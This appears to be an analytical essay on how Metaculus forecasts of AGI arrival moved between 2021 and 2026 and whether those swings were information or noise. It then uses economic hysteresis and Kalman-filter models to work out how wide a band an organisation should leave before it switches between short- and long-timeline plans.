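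Metaculus's question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* is a less extreme case. In February 2025, the median forecast was December 2028, 3.8 years away. Eight months later, the median in Metaculus's stored copy was May 2029, still 3.6 years away.

Forecasters are rarely sure of the yearly chance, however, so the fact that weak AGI has not arrived is evidence about what that chance is. A forecaster who gave weak AGI only a 5% chance each year would have put the probability of it not arriving between March 2023 and June 2026 at 85%, compared with 34% for the forecaster who gave it 28%. The observed wait therefore favours the slower view by a factor of 85 to 34, or 2.5. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the slower one a probability of about 71% and expect more years to remain than she did at the start.

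The forecast for the weak question stayed two years away over that period. Its forecasters may have seen enough progress to offset the time that passed without a resolution, or they may have given that time too little weight.

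## Did the swings carry information about AI progress?

Some of the swings carried a lot of information about AI progress, while others probably carried very little. The drop in 2022 and 2023 mostly reflected new information, since language models gave most forecasters new evidence and the medians have not returned to their earlier levels. The rise in 2021 looks like noise. The drop and rise in 2025 could have been either. The drop in 2026 probably reflected new information, although it's too recent to know whether it will last.

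### Language models, 2021 to 2023

The strong question's median drifted later during 2021, even though AI research was going well. One reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* remembered 2021 as full of results that supported the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models keep getting more capable as they get larger. This reader couldn't think of anything pivotal from around December, when the median seemed to start moving earlier. Google's PaLM and several other striking systems came a few months later. Another reader suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because people had begun to notice it around then.

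The results of spring 2022 were partly foreseeable. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size and computing power, had been public since at least 2020, so a forecaster who took them seriously could have shortened her timeline then. But in a comment on Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), one reader recalls a respectable argument against doing so. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the growth had to stop and progress would probably stall, unless AGI came first.

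In fact, computing power was doubling only every six to ten months, and models gained more from it than the early scaling laws had predicted. Growth in computing power could therefore continue for longer and improve models more than expected. This was new information even for people who already believed in scaling.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. By spring 2023, the strong median was more than eight years earlier than it had been at the end of October 2022. Critics said everyone else should have updated long before, because some insiders had known for years what such models could do. One reader of the 2023 post replied that public access made the difference. Until then, the reader said, AGI news had sounded as breathless as a cryptocurrency scam, and people had to use GPT-4 themselves to tell that it worked when IBM's Watson hadn't. Public release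 therefore gave outsiders evidence that insiders already had.

### Updates that forecasters could have seen coming

Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk for a living, knew the scaling laws, and expected language models to improve fast. Yet when he first used the new models, part of him was surprised, and he became more worried. He suspects this reaction was a mistake. Someone who already expects the next model to be impressive shouldn't change their beliefs much when it is.

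Carlsmith notes that a rational forecaster can often predict the direction of her next update without breaking the rule. In his example, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 42%. She then has an 80% chance of raising her estimate by eight points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32, so the expected change is zero. She would be making a mistake if she said 18% today, because a distant model doesn't feel frightening, and then jumped to 50% when the model she expected arrived.

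Carlsmith made this kind of mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Those numbers implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such AI existed. He realised he would be far more worried than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

His argument suggests that some of the shift in forecasts after a famous release is overdue. The new forecast may be better than the old one, but an organisation would be wrong to conclude that the outlook for AI changed that month. Katja Grace offered him a different explanation, that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, so their forecast depends on what they happen to be thinking about. If she is right, a forecast can swing back and forth without new evidence, even when every consideration behind it is good.

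### Reasoning models and the disappointments of 2025

In late 2024 OpenAI presented o1 and o3, "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Within about two months, the strong median moved 21 months earlier.

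Some of the excitement had less to do with evidence. Wiblin recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company knew how to build AGI, and that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic talked about it arriving in two to five years. These executives knew more than outsiders, but their companies were also selling AI. Wiblin also mentions the publicity for *AI 2027*, though that scenario came out in April 2025, after the median had reached its lowest known value.

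He gives three technical reasons why timelines then lengthened:

- **Weak generalisation.** Developers had trained the models on maths and code, where a computer can check the answer, and many people hoped that the skill would carry over to messier work. It mostly didn't. The models became much better at maths but still couldn't reliably book a flight. One senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that he had lengthened his timeline because this had been a plausible route to very rapid progress.
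- **Costly inference.** More than two-thirds of the improvement seems to have come from giving models longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but the world doesn't have enough chips to go to ten minutes or a hundred for everyday use. Some AI agents already cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer.
- **Inefficient reinforcement learning.** In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. It may write hundreds of pages and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that this training uses computing power perhaps a millionth as efficiently as training a model to predict the next word.

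Wiblin isn't confident in this explanation. AI companies have always scaled up one method until the returns shrank and then found another, moving from next-word prediction to human feedback to reasoning. If they find another method, the limits of the last one are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Other arguments became more prominent in 2025, but forecasters could have used all of them in 2024. AI models don't keep learning on the job as people do. Software engineering is only part of AI research, so automating it would leave other bottlenecks. Improvements also get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones.

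The first *AI 2027* model left out the old argument that improvements get progressively harder to find. Adding it moved the forecast dates one to two years later. The correction was worth making, but it doesn't show that AI progress had slowed.

Progress probably hadn't slowed. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 and other recent models were on the faster trend. The cost argument also weakened quickly. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, and a year later it matched that result for $11 per question.

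80,000 Hours added two more corrections in February 2026. Ord's one-in-a-million estimate was based on limited data from early reasoning models and may be too pessimistic. Several researchers argued that efficiency was the wrong measure, since reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Older models almost never completed software tasks that take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they had to think, while newer ones often complete tasks that take hours. So the failure to generalise was evidence for later dates, but the argument from cost and efficiency was weaker than it looked in 2025.

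### Agents in early 2026

The mood reversed within weeks of Wiblin's recording. Over the winter holidays, programmers and non-programmers had discovered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A Google engineer reported that her team had been working out how to build one system for a year, and that Claude Code produced a similar prototype in an hour. On the same day in early February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and both companies claimed their models had helped develop themselves.

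By 20 March the strong median was fifteen months earlier than at the end of January. 80,000 Hours warned in February that the renewed urgency was probably an overreaction, as the calm of October 2025 had been in the other direction. It also doubted that AI progress had sped up. Models may have improved at a steady rate until they became useful enough for ordinary workplaces, which would make adoption jump. That jump would be new evidence about AI's economic effects, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

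The median had moved six months later again by June, and the year's largest fall, of 27 months, came between then and late October. The February releases don't explain that timing. Either forecasters were slow to absorb what the agents could do, or later evidence moved them. The AI Futures Project's August revision supports the second explanation, at least for two well-informed forecasters, because it drew on AI companies' revenue and the rate at which AI was speeding up their programmers.

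### How accurate have AI forecasters been?

People who make accurate short-term forecasts about AI probably understand what is happening in the field. Epoch AI scored the forecasts that 421 people made around the end of 2024 about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
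| SWE-Bench Verified, software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(The first, second and fifth starting scores include o3, which OpenAI announced after some people had answered.)

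The median forecaster was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The largest error was on revenue, which was almost twice the forecast, partly because the forecast started from an outdated figure. The true revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even if it had tripled, as the more optimistic forecasters expected, it would have reached only about $19 billion.

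So by these measures 2025 was not a disappointing year. People who expected fast progress when timelines were near their shortest were roughly right about benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was somewhat too optimistic about almost every benchmark and far too pessimistic about revenue. That is the reverse of the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but isn't useful. Her forecasts for the end of 2026, which include a revenue rate of $110 billion and a METR time horizon of 24 hours, will soon provide another check.

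However, accuracy over one year can't show whose AGI date is right. Epoch found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year but predict AGI decades apart because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch's example is Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who mainly disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about real work.

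More conventional experts did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a LEAP survey from late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

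The coding result is less dramatic than it sounds because, as one reader pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so the new model raised the number solved by any AI system from three to five. Still, the experts were too cautious at a time when Metaculus's AGI dates were near their latest since 2023, which is some evidence that the pessimism of 2025 went too far.

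The forecasts of early 2023 erred the other way. The weak question's median was then a little over two years away, and slightly later that spring it was January 2026. Both dates have passed, and the question is still open. One reader's trend line for the strong question pointed to October 2025 and was also wrong. A missed median is only weak evidence of error, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see half of these events happen after the median date. The weak question also depends on someone running tests such as the discontinued Loebner Prize.

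### Do earlier revisions predict later ones?

A second test for information can be run before AGI arrives. If a forecaster knows that a rise this month is usually followed by another next month, she should make the whole change now. Revisions to an efficient forecast should therefore be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. A positive correlation suggests that forecasters absorb news too slowly, and a negative one suggests that they overreact or that the forecast contains noise.

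The economist William Nordhaus proposed this test and, in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), applied it to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. He found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf 1984) also found that forecasters took in new information slowly, as if they disliked making large, sudden changes. The strong question's fall in 2022 and 2023 fits this pattern, because the median fell by 17 years by October 2022 and then fell a long way again. But ChatGPT came out between the two falls, so the second may have been a response to new evidence.

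If noise pushes one reading too high, by contrast, the next will probably be lower. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, used this difference to study official estimates of growth in American output, which statisticians revise as more data come in. If early estimates contain random errors, unusually high ones will tend to be revised down. If they already make full use of the available information, nobody can predict the revisions from them. The revisions were large, typically more than two percentage points of annual growth, but almost none were predictable. So a forecast can change a lot even if it contains very little noise.

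Mankiw and Shapiro had final figures for 29 quarters, but AGI forecasters have none. The strong median rose after its earliest date, April 2030, and fell after its latest since 2023, November 2033. Any series does this at a low or high point in the middle, so these reversals aren't evidence of noise.

The variance ratio extends the same idea to longer periods. Suppose a forecast's monthly changes have a variance of 9 squared percentage points. If the changes are independent, the variance of its yearly changes should be twelve times as large, or 108. If the yearly variance is only 36, the ratio is 36/108, or one third, and most of the monthly movement must have reversed within the year. A ratio above 1 means that changes tend to be followed by more changes in the same direction. *Financial Econometrics* (Zivot, 2011) shows that, for two periods, the ratio is 1 plus the correlation between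 successive changes.

The chance of AGI before 2030 on the strong question changed by +9, −16, −2 and +12 points between the five readings from December 2024 to October 2026. The table also includes the median date, which has more readings over the same period, although a rational forecaster's median can move predictably.

| Strong question | Changes | Correlation | Average if changes are independent | Standard error | Variance ratio |
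|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2030 | 4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Median date | 8 | −0.17 | −0.13 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

Both ratios are below 1, which could mean that the swings were noise that later reversed, but short series tend to produce ratios below 1 even when the changes are independent. The usual formula measures each change against the average change, so a few large rises make the other changes look like falls. According to Zivot, the correlation between successive changes averages −0.25 when there are four independent changes, and the strong question has only four changes. The readings are also unevenly spaced, which makes the comparison rougher.

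After four changes, the forecast chance of AGI before 2030 was only three points higher than at the start. Only one in eight combinations of rises and falls of these sizes would end that close to the starting point. But with four changes, no result can be rarer than one in eight, so this test could not have met the one-in-twenty standard that statisticians normally use.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested a bound on how likely a rational forecast is to keep going up and down. A rational forecast of 20% will reach 30% at most two-thirds of the time, and one of 30% will return to 20% at most seven-eighths of the time, so the probability of ten full cycles is below half a percent. The forecast on the strong question went from 39% to 48%, down to 30% and up to 42%, which a rational forecast could do up to 43% of the time. The bound would fall below 5% after about five full cycles between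 30% and 45%.

More data would help, but perhaps not enough. If noise accounts for all of a forecast's movement and each reading contains a new, independent error, successive changes have an average correlation of −0.5. If noise accounts for half of the squared movement, the correlation is −0.25, and detecting it takes about 60 changes. Metaculus has more than 70 months of history for the strong question, which is probably just enough for that test. If noise accounts for a sixth of the squared movement, the excess among the geopolitical volunteers, the correlation is −0.08 and the test needs about 550 changes, or 46 years of monthly readings.

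Those figures assume that errors vanish by the next reading. On Metaculus, an error caused by newcomers can last for months, until other people forecast, so a one-year variance ratio would be more informative than a two-month one. Slow updating by some forecasters could also hide other forecasters' noise, because it makes successive changes tend to go in the same direction. An aggregate can show this kind of momentum even when most of its parts don't. In Zivot's summary of the evidence on stock prices, variance ratios are above 1 for some share indices but usually below 1 for individual shares. Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, found that infrequent trading couldn't fully explain the momentum in share indices.

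Combining several questions would increase the number of forecast changes. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) recommends this when each event has only a few forecasts. It would work poorly for AGI questions, because the same news affects all of them. But a platform could combine hundreds of shorter-term questions about AI to learn whether its forecasters generally overreact.

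### Which swings were information?

The statistical tests can't determine whether the swings carried information about AI progress, so the judgements below depend on whether forecasters had new evidence, whether each change lasted, and whether later events supported it.

| Swing | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Rise during 2021 | Mostly noise |
| Fall from spring 2022 to spring 2023 | Mostly information |
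| Fall from December 2024 to February 2025 | Undetermined |
| Rise from February 2025 to January 2026 | Undetermined |
| Fall and partial recovery, January to June 2026 | Undetermined |
| Fall from June to October 2026 | Probably mostly information |

Nobody has named any bad news for AI that would explain why the forecasts rose in 2021, and they fell back within about a year. The only source for the weak question's fifteen-year rise to 2047 is one person's recollection, so the size of that rise is doubtful.

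The fall of 2022 and 2023 has lasted. Every known reading of the strong median since then lies between April 2030 and November 2033, so at most about two years of the 26-year fall have ever reversed. If most of the fall had been noise, much more of it should have reversed as new forecasters joined. A shared mistake could also last this long, and the weak question's medians from 2023 were probably somewhat too early. But almost everyone who forecasts on the strong question now thinks the old median of 2057 is far too late.

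The fall and rise in AGI timelines in 2025 has two plausible explanations. Reasoning models may have given forecasters a justified hope of very rapid progress, which the forecasters gave up when the models failed to generalise. In that case, even a perfect forecaster would have moved one way and then the other. Or forecasters may have overreacted twice, first to an exciting release and then to arguments they had known about for years. New forecasters joining the pool could also have produced much of either movement.

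Over the two swings, from December 2024 to January 2026, the strong median moved from January 2032 to November 2033, but the passage of time can explain the whole net change. Thirteen months had passed without AGI. Removing those months from the December 2024 forecast and rescaling the rest moves its median to between early 2033 and mid-2034, depending on how much probability those months contained. Forecasters may have learned a good deal about reasoning models in 2025, but on balance it barely changed their view of when AGI would arrive.

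Forecasters had new evidence from coding agents in early 2026, but by June the median had reversed six months of its fifteen-month fall. At least one part of the fall, a seven-month move in 17 days, looks like noise, since nobody commented on the question during that time.

The later fall, from June to October, has better support. Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their timelines in August and gave their reasons. METR then found in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which supported the direction of these changes. METR's evidence can't justify the size of the fall, though, because it comes from one company. If the median goes back to 2033 without a slowdown in AI progress or a deliberate pause, this judgement will have been wrong.

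## How wide should an inaction band be?

Under simple assumptions, an organisation that loses half a year's output whenever it switches plans should wait to switch until the forecast is about 2.6 years past the point where its two plans are equally good. Losing much less output per switch narrows that margin surprisingly little. Noise is a reason to smooth the forecast, which delays action, but the band around the smoothed forecast can stay the same width. The threshold for switching to urgent work should usually be closer to the point where the plans are equally good than the threshold for switching away from it, because time is passing and late work may be useless.

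### Why waiting has value

Dixit's firm demands a margin above its costs because waiting lets it see where the price goes before it commits. The margin can be large when a decision is irreversible. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) finds that, under ordinary conditions, an investor may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

An organisation that can reverse its strategy at some loss gains less from waiting than one that can't reverse it, but it still gains something. Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, points out that a temporary shift can have permanent effects because of the resulting range of inaction. A brief fall in the forecast could therefore move a group onto its short-timeline plan and keep it there for years.

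### The simplest case

Let x be the number of years by which the forecast has passed the point of indifference, in the direction of earlier AGI. If the group is indifferent at seven years remaining, x is 2 when five years remain and −2 when nine remain. The simplest model makes four assumptions:

- The short plan produces ax more per year than the long plan, so it produces less when x is negative.
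- Each switch costs K, in either direction.
- The forecast moves at random with no tendency to rise or fall, and its changes over a year have a variance of σ².
- The group watches the forecast constantly and cares equally about present and future output.

Everything is symmetric, so the group switches to the short plan at x = b and back to the long plan at x = −b. To find b, let D(x) be the extra value, from now on, of being on the short plan instead of the long one. Between the two edges, the short plan earns ax more per year, and D also changes as the forecast moves. Random movement with variance σ² changes D by ½σ²D″ per year on average, where D″ is the curvature of D. These two effects must cancel out:

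½σ²D″ + ax = 0

Two conditions hold at the edge. D(b) must equal K, because there the switch is only just worth its cost. The slope D′(b) must be zero, because if D were still rising, the group would do better to wait a little longer. The solution is

D(x) = (a/σ²)(b²x − x³/3)

Setting D(b) equal to K gives 2ab³/3σ² = K, so

b = (3Kσ²/2a)^(1/3)

Suppose a switch loses half a year's output, with three months spent on the change and three months of work abandoned. Then K = 0.5. Let a be 0.1, so that the better plan produces an extra half a year's output per year when the forecast is five years past the point of indifference. Let σ be 1.5 years. Then b³ = 3 × 0.5 × 2.25 / 0.2, or about 16.9, so b is about 2.6 years. The group should switch to its short plan when the forecast falls to 4.4 years remaining and return to the long one when it rises to 9.6.

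If σ doubles to three years, b rises to about 4.1 years. It rises less than σ does because a more volatile forecast also makes it more likely that the outlook will soon favour one plan strongly.

The same formula appears in finance. In *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (de Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues, 2012), a trader uses a signal that predicts price changes to choose between the largest allowed bet on a rising price and the largest allowed bet on a falling one. The trader should reverse the bet only when the signal passes a threshold, which is the b above if the signal moves at random. De Lataillade and colleagues explain that trading whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost is a mistake, because the gain is calculated without considering the trades that will follow. A planner makes the same mistake by assuming that the new plan will last forever. Even a tiny yearly advantage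 would then eventually make up for the losses from switching, so the planner would switch as soon as the forecast crossed the line.

With a single line and a reading every six months, a group that starts on the line can expect about 1.3 reversals over the first ten readings. With the band, a group that has just switched has a 13% chance of switching back within five years.

### How much precision the band needs

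A band can be too narrow or too wide. Doubling its width halves the number of switches in the long run, but the group then spends longer on the wrong plan, at times when the plan is more wrong. Compared with a group that could switch for free, the average yearly loss is proportional to

K/b + ab²/3σ²

The first term is the loss from switching and the second is the loss from being on the wrong plan. Their sum is smallest at the same b as before.

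| Distance from indifference to each edge | Compared with the best distance | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 years | half | 42% |
| 1.9 years | three-quarters | 8% |
| 2.6 years | best | – |
| 3.8 years | one and a half times | 19% |
| 5.1 years | double | 67% |

An organisation that gets the width wrong by a quarter therefore loses little. Nobody can measure a or K precisely, but a rough estimate is enough. If staff discuss K and estimate it at three to nine months of output, b is between 2.0 and 2.9 years.

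### Why small costs still give wide bands

Because b is proportional to the cube root of K, K has to fall to an eighth of its value for the band to halve. Even if switching lost the group only 1% of a year's output, or less than four days of work, the group should let the forecast move about eight months past the point of indifference before switching.

This is because the two plans are almost equally good near the point of indifference. Half a year past that point, the group loses only 5% of its annual output each year by following the wrong plan. But a switch near that point sets the group back as much as a switch anywhere else, and it is the most likely to need reversing.

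Dixit (1991) found the same effect for firms that pay a small cost whenever they change a price. Hysteresis was about a hundred times larger than under earlier models' assumptions. *Real Option AI* (2025) models an AI company that pays a fixed cost to patch a released system or change course. A higher cost widens the band, so the company tolerates worse performance or more misalignment before it acts, and it makes the eventual intervention larger.

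An organisation that can move a few staff at a time can instead choose any mix of the two plans. Small errors then matter even less, because a slightly wrong mix is almost as good as the best one. If each adjustment has a fixed cost, the width of the band is proportional to the fourth root of that cost, as *Balancing small fixed and proportional transaction cost in trading strategies* (2013) finds for investors. The cost must therefore fall to a sixteenth of its original level for the band to halve.

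### Reviews every six months

Few organisations watch a forecast constantly. When a scheduled review finds that the forecast has crossed the trigger, it will usually have moved some way past it, so the trigger should be closer to the point of indifference. On average, a random walk overshoots by about 0.58 of its typical step. With σ = 1.5, the typical step over six months is 1.06 years, so the overshoot is about 0.6 years and the trigger should be about 2.0 years from indifference instead of 2.6. The example group checks every six months, so its band from five to nine years is about right for these numbers.

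### Smoothing out noise

So far, x has been the forecast that a well-informed person would make given the evidence. Published forecasts are noisy measures of x, so the organisation has to estimate it.

A Kalman filter is a running estimate that weights each new reading by its reliability. At each reading, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new figure:

new estimate = old estimate + g × (reading − old estimate)

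The weight g is called the gain. A gain of 1 means taking each reading at face value, while a gain of 0 means ignoring it. If S is the variance of the organisation's uncertainty about x just before the reading, and r is the variance of the noise, the best gain is S/(S + r).

Suppose readings come every six months and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so r = 2.25. Real movement adds 1.125 to the variance every six months, which is half of σ². After a few readings, the filter settles into a repeating cycle:

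| Stage | Variance of the uncertainty about x |
|---|---|
| After the last reading | 1.125 |
| After six months of real movement | 2.25 |
| After the next reading, with a gain of 2.25/(2.25 + 2.25) = 0.5 | 1.125 |

Each reading removes 1.125 of variance, the same amount that six months of real movement added. A rational estimate's expected squared movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so the estimate also moves with a variance of 1.125 per six months, or 2.25 per year. This equals σ², so the filtered estimate varies as much as the truth does. Six-month changes in the raw readings have a much larger variance of 1.125 + 2 × 2.25, or about 5.6, because both the old and the new reading contain noise.

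The payoff difference is proportional to x, so its expected value depends only on the estimate of x. The organisation therefore faces the original problem, with the estimate in place of the true value of x and σ unchanged. Its band should be exactly as wide as it would be without noise.

Control theorists call this kind of result the separation principle. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) attributes it to linear movement, linear observations and quadratic costs. In that setting, the best policy replaces the hidden state with its Kalman estimate. In *Firm Uncertainty Cycles and the Propagation of Nominal Shocks*, Baley and Blanco (2019) describe a similar result for firms that can't see their own productivity clearly. They explain that if noise is the only complication, every firm ends up tracking its productivity with constant precision, and the economy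 behaves like the standard model without noise.

However, noise does waste time. The table compares a single false reading with a lasting shift of the same size, starting from an estimate of zero.

| Reading | False alarm: reading | Estimate | Lasting shift: reading | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | 2.8 |

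With a trigger at 2.0, an organisation that uses the filtered estimate would not switch plans after the false alarm, and would switch at the second reading of the lasting shift, six months late. If it applied the same trigger to raw readings, it would switch at once in both cases. After the false alarm, it would then stay on the wrong plan, because a reading of zero is inside the band.

An organisation that acts on raw readings needs a wider band. Every reading is another chance for noise to push the figure past the trigger, so the organisation tends to switch while the true value is still close to the point of indifference. By a rough calculation, the best trigger is between 3 and 3.5 years for raw readings, compared with 2.0 for the filtered estimate. Some organisations may prefer raw readings because they need no calculation at each review, but the response to a real shift then depends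 partly on luck.

If the standard deviation of the noise doubles to three years, the best gain drops to 0.3 and the average delay grows from six months to about fourteen months, but the band around the estimate stays the same.

*Optimal Switching Problems under Partial Information* (Li, Nyström and Olofsson, 2014) studies a more general case in which a manager chooses among several modes of production and sees only a noisy signal of the conditions that determine profits. It also turns the problem into one with full information, but the manager may need the whole probability distribution of the hidden conditions instead of just its mean. A safety organisation may need the whole distribution too if its payoffs aren't proportional to x, which will be the case near a deadline.

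### When the amount of noise is unknown

The example assumed that the organisation knows how much of a forecast's movement is noise, which the statistical tests on past AGI forecasts can't yet show. But the gain doesn't need to be exact. In the example, the best gain of 0.5 leaves a typical error of 1.06 years. A gain of 0.3 raises that error by 15% and a gain of 0.7 raises it by 8%, while taking every reading at face value raises it by 41%. Almost any smoothing is therefore better than none, and smoothing too little is slightly safer here than smoothing too much.

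The width of the band depends on how much of the movement in forecasts is real. Suppose an organisation's raw readings typically change by 2.4 years in six months. If the noise is as large as in the example, σ is 1.5 and b is 2.6 years for a group that watches constantly. If all the movement is real, σ is about 3.4 and b is 4.4 years. Choosing the wrong one of these widths increases the loss by 25% to 37%, but a compromise of 3.3 years increases it by no more than 8% in either case. An organisation that doesn't know how much of the movement is real should therefore choose a width between the two.

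The right width also depends on how the true outlook moves. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* warns that policy conclusions can be misleading if they assume a convenient random process that doesn't match what decision-makers expect. If the true outlook tends to drift back towards the point of indifference, closing half of any gap in about seventeen months, the formula from de Lataillade and colleagues gives a b of 3.4 years instead of 2.6, because an advantage that will probably fade has to be larger to justify a switch. In the extreme case, where the outlook in one six-month period is unrelated to the outlook in the next, the group should switch only if the gain over the next six months alone covers the cost. That requires the forecast to be ten years past indifference.

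### Errors that forecasters share

Following several forecasters reduces noise only if their errors differ. If five forecasters each have noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 years and their errors are independent, the noise in their average is 0.67 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is 1.24 years. The best gain is 0.77 in the first case but only 0.57 in the second. Since AGI forecasters influence each other, an organisation that treats them as independent will overreact when their forecasts move together.

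The Kalman filter above also assumes that each reading contains a new, independent error, but shared errors can last for several readings. If the false alarm in the table had lasted for two readings, the estimate would have reached 2.3 and crossed the trigger. More smoothing would help but would also slow the response to every real shift. A better check is evidence that doesn't depend on forecasters, such as measurements of what AI systems can do.

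### Sudden jumps

Most months bring little news about AGI, but a few bring a lot. Baley and Blanco study this pattern in firms that set prices. Each firm knows when a large shock has hit it, for example because its management has changed, but not the shock's size or whether it is good or bad. The firm's uncertainty jumps when the shock hits, then shrinks as the firm learns.

The same thing can happen after an important AI release or a report such as METR's in November 2026. If an event of unknown size adds a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of two years) in the worked example, the best gain rises from 0.50 to 0.74 at the next reading, then falls to 0.55 and 0.51. An organisation should therefore give more weight to forecasts published soon after a big event. A filter with a fixed gain of 0.5 would respond too slowly in that period, when speed is most useful.

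Higher uncertainty widens a firm's inaction band, because the firm can learn more by waiting, but it also makes the firm's estimate move more. Baley and Blanco show that the second effect is stronger, so uncertain firms change their prices more often and by larger amounts. They are also more likely to make another change soon after the first, because their first judgement may have been wrong. Changing plans twice within a year of a major surprise therefore does not prove that an organisation's rule is bad, although the organisation can limit the disruption by starting with steps that are easy to undo.

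### Unequal costs in the two directions

Switching to the short plan may cost more or less than switching back. In the simplest model, this doesn't affect the band, because a group can't switch to the short plan twice without switching back in between, so only the total cost of the round trip matters. If one switch costs 0.8 and the other 0.2, the band is the same as if each cost 0.5. The cost of the first switch matters more if AGI may arrive before the group switches back.

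Unequal harm from being on the wrong plan does make the band lopsided. Let the loss grow by a₁ for each year the forecast lies on the urgent side and by a₂ for each year on the other side. If u is the distance to the urgent edge and v the distance to the other one, the best band satisfies

a₁u² = a₂v² and a₁u³ + a₂v³ = 3σ²K

Suppose being late with the short plan is four times as harmful as being hasty, so a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1. Then u falls from 2.6 to 1.4 years, while v rises slightly to 2.8. The group switches to the short plan with 5.6 years remaining instead of 4.4, but hardly changes when it returns to the long plan.

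A band can even be lopsided enough to favour giving up early. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm with a research project whose outcome it can't predict. The firm still waits longer than usual before starting, but it may abandon the project while expected profits are positive.

### The passing of time

The formula for b assumes that x has no tendency to rise or fall. But if the median date stays the same, the years remaining fall by one every year. Adding a steady fall of m years per year changes the equation for D to

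½σ²D″ + mD′ + ax = 0

The conditions at the two edges stay the same. For the group with K = 0.5, a = 0.1 and σ = 1.5, the triggers move as follows:

| Average fall in years remaining, per year | Take up the short plan at | Return to the long plan at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 years remaining | 9.6 years remaining |
| Half a year | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| One year | 5.9 | 11.6 |

The group will probably move to its short plan as time passes anyway, so switching early mostly means making the same change sooner. Returning to the long plan is harder to justify, because the group would probably soon have to switch again. The bottom row applies when the median date doesn't tend to move later, and the top row applies when it moves a year later every year, as the weak question's median roughly did between March 2023 and June 2026.

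A plan that is slow to set up needs an even earlier trigger. *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014) studies investments that take time to complete, and finds that the best rule uses the demand expected on completion. This is today's demand plus the average yearly change multiplied by the building time in years. If the years remaining fall by one a year and the short plan takes two years to set up, a group with nine years remaining can expect to have seven when the plan is ready. It should therefore make the same decision at nine years that it would make at seven if the plan were ready immediately.

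### Deadlines

AGI may also arrive before a programme has done any good. Suppose the median forecast is exactly right and a programme takes three years to produce benefits. If AGI is ten years away, the programme has seven useful years, and starting a year late loses one of them. If AGI is five years away, the same delay loses one of two useful years, and if it is four years away, the delay loses the only one.

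Whether this should narrow the band depends on what the useful time is worth. If every useful year is worth the same, a deadline can widen the band, because the group has less time to make up for what it loses by switching. *Optimal Trading with Alpha Predictors* (2015) finds that when a trader must finish by the end of the day, the range in which the trader does nothing widens as the end approaches. For the example group, if the short plan would have only one useful year and there were no later chance to switch, the forecast would have to be five years past the point of indifference for switching to be worthwhile.

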